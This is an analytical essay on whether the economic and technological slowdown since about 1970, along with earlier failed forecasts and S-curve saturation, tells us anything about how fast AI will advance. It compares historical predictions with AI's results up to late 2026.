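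Crawford also began as a sceptic about the slowdown. He disliked the common exercise of looking around a room, ignoring all the screens, and asking what has changed since 1973. He reasoned that every technology slows down once it matures and inventors move on to new ones, so the rest will look stagnant if one leaves out the field where most of the progress is happening.

He changed his mind when he drew up a timeline of major inventions in manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and information. Between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, inventions such as synthetic fertiliser, the internal combustion engine, electric power, vaccines and radio transformed all six. Since about 1970, he could find a comparable transformation only in computing and communications, so he roughly counted one technological revolution under way, down from five at once.

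The count depends on what Crawford considers a revolution. He leaves out container shipping because it did nothing for passengers, and genetic engineering because it had not yet reached its potential. Someone using a broader definition could count three. Still, it is hard to think of anything since 1970 that changed transport as much as the car did, so his general point probably holds.

Crawford thought that digital technology was due to level off and worried that the world might go from one revolution to none. He put most of his hope in genetic engineering. His essay came out less than two years before ChatGPT and doesn't mention AI as a candidate for the next revolution, so he could be right about the past fifty years and still have missed what was coming.

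### What a real slowdown implies for AI

The evidence for a slowdown in the United States and other rich countries is good, but nearly everyone who makes the case for one exempts computing. Thiel contrasts progress in computing ("bits") with slow progress in physical technology ("atoms"). The only revolution Crawford still recognizes is the digital one, and chips improved faster than anything else Bloom and colleagues studied. AI belongs to computing, the part of technology that kept advancing.

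A slowdown averaged over the economy is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI systems will improve. The evidence would be stronger if the causes of the slowdown were spreading into computing. Cowen and Southwood suspect that science has become too bureaucratic, with each result requiring more people and more procedure. AI research could go the same way, particularly if projects become so expensive that only a few large organisations can run them.

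Gordon's explanation gives much less reason to expect a slowdown in AI. If growth slowed because electrification and plumbing were finished, it doesn't follow that a technology at an early stage is nearly finished too. Cowen and Southwood suggest that growth might recover only with a new general-purpose technology, and they note that some people propose AI. deBoer would call that wishful thinking, and he is right that needing a breakthrough doesn't make one likely, though the need isn't evidence against one either.

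deBoer's evidence works better against Kurzweil's bolder claim that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. deBoer points out that the fifteen years from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14 changed far less than the fifteen from Sputnik to the last Moon landing. If progress slowed for half a century, that claim is wrong, but forecasts based on AI's own rate of improvement don't depend on it.

In *AI Hype and the End of Innovation*, he also argues that the excitement about AI arises because smartphones have become a mature product and technology companies badly need something new to sell to customers and investors. This is probably partly true, and it is a good reason to discount what company executives promise. But a company that badly needs a new product may still have one that works, so the argument tells us little about AI itself.

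### Housing, energy, transport and health care

In another version of the stagnation argument, AI may improve very quickly but the economy probably won't. In his 2026 essay, deBoer writes that no program has ever laid a water pipe. He complains that language models produce text, images and apps, which were already abundant, when people need cheaper energy, more housing, better cancer treatments and working public transport.

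The economist Eli Dourado made a similar case in his 2023 essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. He looked at housing, energy, transport and health care, which account for much of people's spending and have had disappointing productivity growth. He argued that rules, permits and public opposition often hold these industries back more than a shortage of intelligence does. AI might design a better apartment block, but that doesn't help if the city forbids anyone to build it. It might suggest a promising drug, but the drug would still need years of trials on patients. He thought AI could therefore turn out like the internet, which changed how people spend their days but did little for measured productivity.

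A hypothetical example shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose these four industries account for half of all spending, and AI doesn't make them any more productive but makes everything else ten times cheaper to produce. If people keep buying everything in the same proportions, what used to cost $100 now costs $55: $50 for the first half and $5 for the second. The economy can then produce about 1.8 times as much as before. Even if the second half became free, output could only double.

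A 1.8-fold increase in the size of the economy is much less than the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. But if it happened over twenty years, productivity would grow by about 3% a year, faster than TFP grew in Gordon's great half-century. So the bottlenecks in this example prevent explosive growth, but they don't make AI's effect small. For the effect to be small, AI would also have to do little for the other half of the economy, or take much longer to spread through it.

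The four industries also differ in how much AI could help them. Much of health care is intellectual work, such as reading scans, choosing treatments and dealing with insurers, and AI could do more of it if regulators and doctors allowed it. Self-driving cars could make transport cheaper without new roads. Housing looks much harder to improve, since land in popular cities is scarce and neighbours can vote against new building. AI could make some bottlenecks worse, for example if its data centres compete with homes and factories for electricity.

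Dourado identifies particular obstacles and explains how they would work, so this argument is probably the most useful one to take from the record of stagnation. But it is about GDP, and a system that could do most of the work of lawyers, engineers and doctors would be advanced AI even if house prices never fell.

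## AI's own record of forecasts and results

Human-level AI was one of the unmet promises of the 1960s. Old AI forecasts are a much closer comparison for today's than old forecasts of flying cars or Moon bases, because they concern the same technology and often came from the same kind of people.

### What the first AI researchers expected

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, helped write some of the first AI programs. In a 1957 talk, published with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958, he forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. His best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. People usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many old AI forecasts in context for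 Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996, certainly by 2026 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines will tackle the hardest scientific problems, and science will advance explosively | 1978 | Not by then |
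| Marvin Minsky, 1967: researchers will have largely solved the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | Not by 2000 |

Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the hype in some of these forecasts. Simon wrote, right after his famous line, that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. This is only a partial defence, because comparative advantage determines who does each job when machines could do all of them. Simon was still forecasting machines that could do every job, and they are now 46 years late.

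The British mathematician I. J. Good estimated that a machine cleverer than any human would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. After inflation that is roughly $5 billion, not far from what companies now spend to train a leading model. His dates were much less accurate. By 1970 he had moved the machine's arrival to about 1994, give or take ten years.

The most extreme forecast of the period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The same article made clear errors, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon alone for months. But nobody disputes that Minsky wrote the 1967 forecast.

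Researchers as a group were less confident than Simon. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly three in five were too optimistic, but the largest group was right to expect it to take more than 50 years.

### Was the field always over-hyped?

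Early AI programs worked on carefully simplified problems and failed on realistic ones. Many searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a ten-step problem has ten billion. In 1966 an official American committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none soon would, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

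Muehlhauser found little evidence for the common account that AI researchers then kept promising human-level machines and kept failing. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Some of these were useful. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against overclaiming.

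A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found 65, only three of them made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collection because about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups of people, one of them a circle of futurists who knew one another. Only five came from AI scientists before 1971. All five rested on the assumption that a few general principles of reasoning would soon explain most of intelligence, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

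This record is still serious evidence, because the people who knew most about AI were wrong by decades about when it would match humans, and better-informed outsiders might have caught the mistake. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day in a report for RAND, the research institute that produced the 1964 expert forecasts. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but was impressed by it. He thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, though AI researchers hardly answered him.

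Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, identified part of the problem in 1961. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a new type of computer, in which many components perform each function together and no single component has an easily described job. He knew of very few such devices. The neural networks behind today's AI fit this description reasonably well, so forecasters now have a working example of what Shannon thought was missing. However, Simon also believed he had the main ingredients, and something else could be missing this time.

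### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. Programs can now read some kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still need radiologists, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of places to train them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton was therefore much closer to right about what software could do with an image than about whether to keep training radiologists.

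Forecasts about driverless cars have failed more clearly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has collected twenty that industry executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), the deadlines for eighteen had passed by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and none had come true.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had about 1,800 vehicles in five American cities in August 2025 and planned to reach ten cities by the end of 2026. But staff in a control centre still help the cars out of situations they can't handle. Waymo doesn't publish how often this happens, though Brooks reports a common belief that it happens every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for help that staff fell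 behind and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

Driving resembles the stalled technologies in some ways. A mistake can kill a bystander, each city has its own streets and rules, and a car that drives well 99% of the time is worth far less than a perfect one. An AI system that drafts contracts with the same error rate is already useful, because a lawyer can correct the draft before anyone signs it. Driverless cars are probably a better guide than contract drafting to work that nobody can check in time, which includes much of medicine.

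### A sceptic's dated predictions

Brooks made his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He used three labels: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. The predictions cover driverless and electric cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and most looked pessimistic at the time.

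Brooks judged in January 2026 that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In his newest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he graded seven more, some ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open. He had predicted that robots would not help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and he has yet to see a solid demonstration of even one of these tasks. He had also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%.

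These results are good evidence that enthusiasts expected robots and self-driving cars too soon. They are weaker evidence that Brooks knows when these technologies will arrive, since a "no earlier than" prediction is correct even if the event never happens.

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. This prediction arguably failed, since he wrote that by the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. He doesn't count it as such a service because remote staff assist the cars and passengers have less choice about where to get in and out than in an ordinary taxi. His standard is reasonable and he explains it openly, but a less strict grader would say that he missed by eight years, about as badly as the executives did in the other direction.

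Brooks also predicted that researchers would agree on AI's "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, became that in 2023. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be.

Most of Brooks's open predictions are about machines that move in the physical world, so his good record is weak evidence about software that writes, programs or proves theorems. His record fits the pattern in the 1960s forecasts, where predictions about moving information did far better than predictions about moving people. Brooks accepts that AI coding assistants made real progress in 2025, although he calls the field narrow. He also thinks people wrongly assume that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

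### Researchers whose dates moved closer

Since the 2010s, pollsters have asked AI researchers about human-level AI fairly often. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, found a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run a larger series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 738 researchers surveyed a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, and those surveyed in 2016 had put it at about 2061. Changes in wording probably don't explain the shift, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert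 Survey on Progress in AI* describes the questions as nearly identical to those in the two earlier surveys.

In these surveys, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The old joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away was roughly true of the surveys until 2022, but not afterwards.

The forecast dates are not very reliable. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Yet a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two questions are nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people who choose to work in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. Neither problem easily explains why the answers moved by 13 years in one year, but researchers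 could have overreacted to ChatGPT, which was released between the two surveys. Finding out whether they expected too little progress before ChatGPT or too much after it requires comparing forecasts with results.

### Forecasts compared with results

The Forecasting Research Institute made such a comparison. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, it ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on world politics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

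Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three of these involved MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

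| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. Better language models raise every score at once, so the four surprises aren't independent and count as perhaps one or two. Forecasters should also expect some unlikely things to happen.

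But the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The forecasters thus overestimated progress in heavy equipment while underestimating it in software, so correcting all their forecasts for "hype" would have made the AI ones less accurate.

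A simple formula that extended trends did better than the individual forecasters across the 38 questions, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The result still gives some support for starting a forecast from a measured trend.

The Millennium Prize Problems are a harder test. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 only one had been solved. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed a regular panel on AI, including 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, about the problems. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

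In September 2026, OpenAI's model solved a Millennium problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for this kind of result. Forecasters were still too cautious afterwards. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

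The same pattern appears in software. The evaluation group METR measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take an expert. In spring 2026 the figure was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

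Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress. He found that the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that advanced AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to find that others were too slow, but he also reports his own misses, such as giving a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

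His comparison is also more favorable to company heads than some of their statements warrant. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed without any such system. *Introducing LEAP* lists his forecast alongside one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has about a year left to run.

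According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment and GDP by now. Someone could therefore have predicted the economic effects correctly while badly misjudging AI's technical progress.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the day after it appeared. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof would come around 2050.

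In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to prove one important theorem within ten years. In the autumn of 2026, AI models produced hundreds of results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of the field in every dimension. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

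AI's results in mathematics call for cautious interpretation, partly because people had already done some of the groundwork. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR, for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The AI proofs are also hard to learn from. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to gain any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper.

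Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof completely and a model can make as many attempts as its owner will pay for. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a business plan that way. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could still struggle to plan a wedding even after solving the hardest problems in mathematics.

AI models' abilities are uneven, even on easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if a model answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual errors, such as misreading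 an image.

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a thirty-step job without a mistake only about 55% of the time. AI systems can catch many of their own mistakes, so they may end up with a correct result much more often than that. But a system will not catch a mistake that it repeats each time it checks.

AI is further behind in physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model that wasn't designed mainly to control a body, but a robot that fails two times in five is no use in a kitchen, and a simulation omits much of what makes real robots difficult. Brooks expects working robots to remain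 far less dexterous than human hands until after 2036. This test doesn't contradict him, though advanced AI doesn't depend on dexterous robots.

### How far this outweighs the flying cars

We can now observe AI's own progress, so the stalled technologies add little evidence about how fast AI is currently improving. An example with partly invented numbers shows how much stronger the direct evidence can be. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave odds of 1 to 3 that AI would improve much faster than superforecasters expected, and thought that such fast improvement would have a 60% chance of producing scores like those in the tournament. Superforecasters gave such scores a probability of about 10%. Even if all four results count as a single observation, the likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the odds to 2 to 1.

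AI's record also weakens the version of the argument based on forecasters' track records, which depends on forecasters tending to expect too much. Simon, Good and the executives who promised driverless cars did expect too much, but recent forecasts of what AI software would be able to do have mostly expected too little. Correcting for optimism is still sensible when the forecaster runs an AI company, or when the forecast is about robots, vehicles or how soon an industry will change. But correcting independent forecasters' estimates of AI test scores in this way would recently have made most of the estimates worse.

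Nobody has yet been able to check the most important forecast, which is when AGI will arrive. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Multiplying these gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. AI that does most of what skilled people do could come well before that.

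The experts gave those answers before AI had solved either Millennium problem, but after a run of results that had surprised them. They may be underestimating progress toward AGI, as they underestimated progress on the tests. Or they may expect the last part of a job to take much longer to automate than the first, as seems to have happened with driverless cars. A record of forecasts about tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because both imply high scores in 2026. Researchers could distinguish them by having AI systems do whole jobs in ordinary workplaces for months and counting how often a person had to step in.

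## Whether AI's growth will level off as travel speed did

The saturation form of the argument is the strongest of the three because nothing AI has done so far contradicts it. Someone can accept that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and still expect its progress to flatten before it can do most skilled work. Aircraft speeds also rose quickly for half a century before leveling off.

### What an engineer in 1965 could expect

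Maciej Cegłowski made the comparison in a talk to designers, published as Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014). He asked them to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965, born around the time of the first powered flights. In the engineer's lifetime, airliner speeds had risen from 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s to 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 in the 1950s, with the Boeing 707. By 1965 astronauts were in orbit, practising for missions to the Moon.

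The engineer's employer, Boeing, expected travel speeds to keep rising. It had put its best people on a supersonic airliner and planned the 747 as a stopgap, to carry freight once the faster aircraft entered service. Pan Am collected more than 90,000 names on a waiting list for flights to the Moon.

From the mid-1920s to 1958, airliner speeds grew by about 5.5% a year. Had that rate continued, airliners would have been flying at about 20,000 kilometres an hour by 2014. The Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner at the time of the talk, flies at about 900 kilometres an hour, slightly slower than the 707.

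Cegłowski gives three reasons why speeds stopped rising. Each increase cost more than the last, because pushing air aside at high speed takes exotic materials and a lot of fuel. Supersonic aircraft also had side effects that people wouldn't accept, including sonic booms and exhaust that damaged the ozone layer. And ordinary jets were good enough, since very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

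### How his forecast for computing has fared

Cegłowski thought computing had reached the same point. Around 2005 Intel was working on a 7-gigahertz processor, but it gave off too much heat, so the company put several slower processors on each chip instead. People were also switching to phones, which were less powerful than desktop computers but good enough for taking pictures and using the internet. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably the same as that of 2014.

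He was right about processor speeds, as the fastest desktop processors still run at only about 6 gigahertz. His prediction about the internet has 34 years left. So far, most web pages look much as they did in 2014, although many people now ask a chatbot instead of searching for a page.

But he was wrong that the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. The computers of 2014 were good enough for what people did with them then. Developers later found a use that needed far more computing power, whereas nobody has found a new use for crossing the Atlantic at Mach 2.

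His view of AI has held up worst. He said that serious researchers found progress slow and linear, and that the most advanced simulation of intelligence was of a worm with 302 neurons. Brain simulation turned out to be a poor measure of progress, since AI developers advanced rapidly without it. Elon Musk, whom he was mocking, wasn't right either. Musk had warned that something seriously dangerous could happen within ten years, but that period passed without a disaster caused by AI.

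What counts as "good enough" also differs between travel and skilled work. Someone who can already reach any large city within a day gains little from a faster aeroplane. But a law firm whose AI can draft a contract and can't negotiate one still has to pay a negotiator, so it has a reason to want better AI until the AI can do the whole job. Many people will be satisfied sooner, because they use AI for simple tasks such as finding a recipe. But AI that is good enough for skilled work is more or less what "advanced AI" means.

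### A speed curve that reached infinity

Cegłowski showed his audience a chart from the period on which transport speed was climbing toward interstellar travel. People sometimes say that a chart of this kind had humans travelling faster than light by 1982. That story comes from G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996) dates his article *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative* to May 1961. In an excerpt from the article, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, Stine (1961) went further and predicted that vehicles with people aboard would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

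Stine plotted the top speed of each kind of transport against the date. A person could run at 10 miles an hour in 30,000 BC and ride a horse at 30 by 2000 BC. Trains reached 128 miles an hour in 1905, and aeroplanes went from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. He said he had no idea how anyone would achieve near-infinite speed, but he concluded from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming.

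The same method had worked well over a shorter period. Stine reports that US Air Force officers drew a speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth in January 1959. Stine told this story after the event and could easily have improved it. If it is accurate, extending the curve worked very well four years ahead, even though it produced an absurd forecast over 21 years.

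In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 11 kilometres a second, roughly 1/27,000 of the speed of light, and nobody has travelled much faster since. Tom Murphy calculated in *You Call this Progress?* (Do the Math, 2015) that the greatest height a person could reach and survive grew about tenfold every decade between the first aeroplane and the first Moon landing. If that growth had continued, someone would have been twice as far away as Pluto by 2015.

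The writer Damien Broderick pointed out the flaw in Stine's speed curve in *STINE* (1997): it joined four or five quite separate histories. Stine noticed that the speed of each type of vehicle levelled off near a practical limit, and that the overall curve kept rising only because inventors found new types. He then assumed that they would find another one after the rocket.

Stine's curve also rose faster than an exponential one. Something that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite. On Stine's curve the percentage kept rising, and growth of that kind reaches infinity on a particular date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad mentions a 1960 model of the same type in which the world's population becomes infinite in 2026. The actual population is about 8.3 billion. He also describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which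 a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The failure of such curves is a good reason to distrust forecasts of unlimited growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will be able to do most skilled work, because that might take only a few more years of ordinary growth.

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. Early on, it is almost identical to an exponential:

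exponential: size = M × e^(a × (t − t₀))

S-curve: size = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the S-curve reaches half of M, and a is the initial growth rate. On the S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The table shows how slowly the two curves separate.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | How far the exponential is above the S-curve | Growth still to come |
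|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 13% | 87% | 15% | Almost 8-fold |
| 25% | 75% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has spent his career fitting S-curves, thinks most people would notice a 15% gap between an S-curve and an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he therefore says the two visibly diverge when the S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling. Before then, someone whose data are accurate only to within 15% can't tell whether the ceiling is ten times today's level or ten thousand times.

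When Modis fitted an S-curve to the world's population during the twentieth century, he got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he fitted one to the population since the time of Christ, he got 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. He warns that a ceiling estimated from the beginning of a curve can be wrong by up to 75% in either direction. But 75% below 1.75 trillion is about 440 billion, still far above 9 billion, so the uncertainty must be larger than he says.

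### Modis against Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity, has argued that many technologies are approaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that an exponential curve has no knee. Redrawing the same curve with a different vertical scale moves the apparent bend to a different date.

This is correct, but Modis then tried to estimate the ceiling from the knee. He looked at world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and judged that each had begun to look explosive at between 3% and 28% of its ceiling. He concluded that a trend that looks explosive today should have at most about a 30-fold increase left, which he rounded up to 100-fold to be safe. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis 2011) reduced this to between 7-fold and 10-fold. It argued that nothing below a tenth of its final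 size can affect society very seriously, just as rabbits can still eat a tree seedling below a tenth of its full height.

The knee, the point where a trend starts to look explosive, is a poor guide to the ceiling because, as Modis himself noted, its position depends on who is looking and on what scale. The rule has also failed on one of his own examples. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, which implies a ceiling below 25 billion, but by 2021 Apple was selling a chip with more than 50 billion.

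His forecast for the internet failed in the same way. *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) was published when 68% of Americans were online, and it announced that the boom years were over. Modis expected use to level off at 72% in the United States and about 67% in the European Union, and to reach 33% in the rest of the world within ten years.

By 2012, 81% of Americans were online, according to figures that Asymco (2014) quotes. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's population now uses the internet. Outside the United States and the European Union, the figure is about 74%, more than twice the ceiling Modis expected. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) gives 32% for low-income countries, so only the poorest countries are near the level at which he expected growth to pause in most of the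 world. He did say that growth would resume there after a lull of a decade or more.

Modis was right that internet use would follow an S-curve. It can't exceed 100%, and in rich countries it has nearly stopped growing. But he misjudged where the curve would level off even though he knew the highest possible value, which nobody knows for AI.

Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. Modis answers that progress is slow between one S-curve and the next, and that the whole series eventually levels off too.

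The history of transport fits both of them. For more than a century, a faster vehicle arrived whenever an old type reached its limit, as Kurzweil would expect. Then nobody found an affordable successor to the jet airliner. Computing has so far followed Kurzweil's pattern. When single processors stopped getting much faster, chipmakers put many of them side by side, which happened to be what AI needed. That doesn't guarantee another successor, so a forecaster has to ask how much further each of the things AI depends on can go.

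### How many more doublings the economy can carry

Money is the easiest of these to check. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) adds up the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft, most of which now goes on data centres and chips. Their combined spending was 1.33% of US output in 2025 and 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. NASA's whole budget was about 0.7% at its peak in 1966, so the five companies are now spending about three times as much relative to the economy.

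The comparison is rough. Some of the money goes abroad and some has little to do with AI, but many other companies also invest in AI.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. A rise from 1.33% of output to 2.3% in a year means doubling about every 15 months, so three more doublings would take spending to 18.4% of output by around 2030. All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and shops, is roughly 18% of output. Companies would then have to stop building almost everything else, unless AI had made the whole economy much larger.

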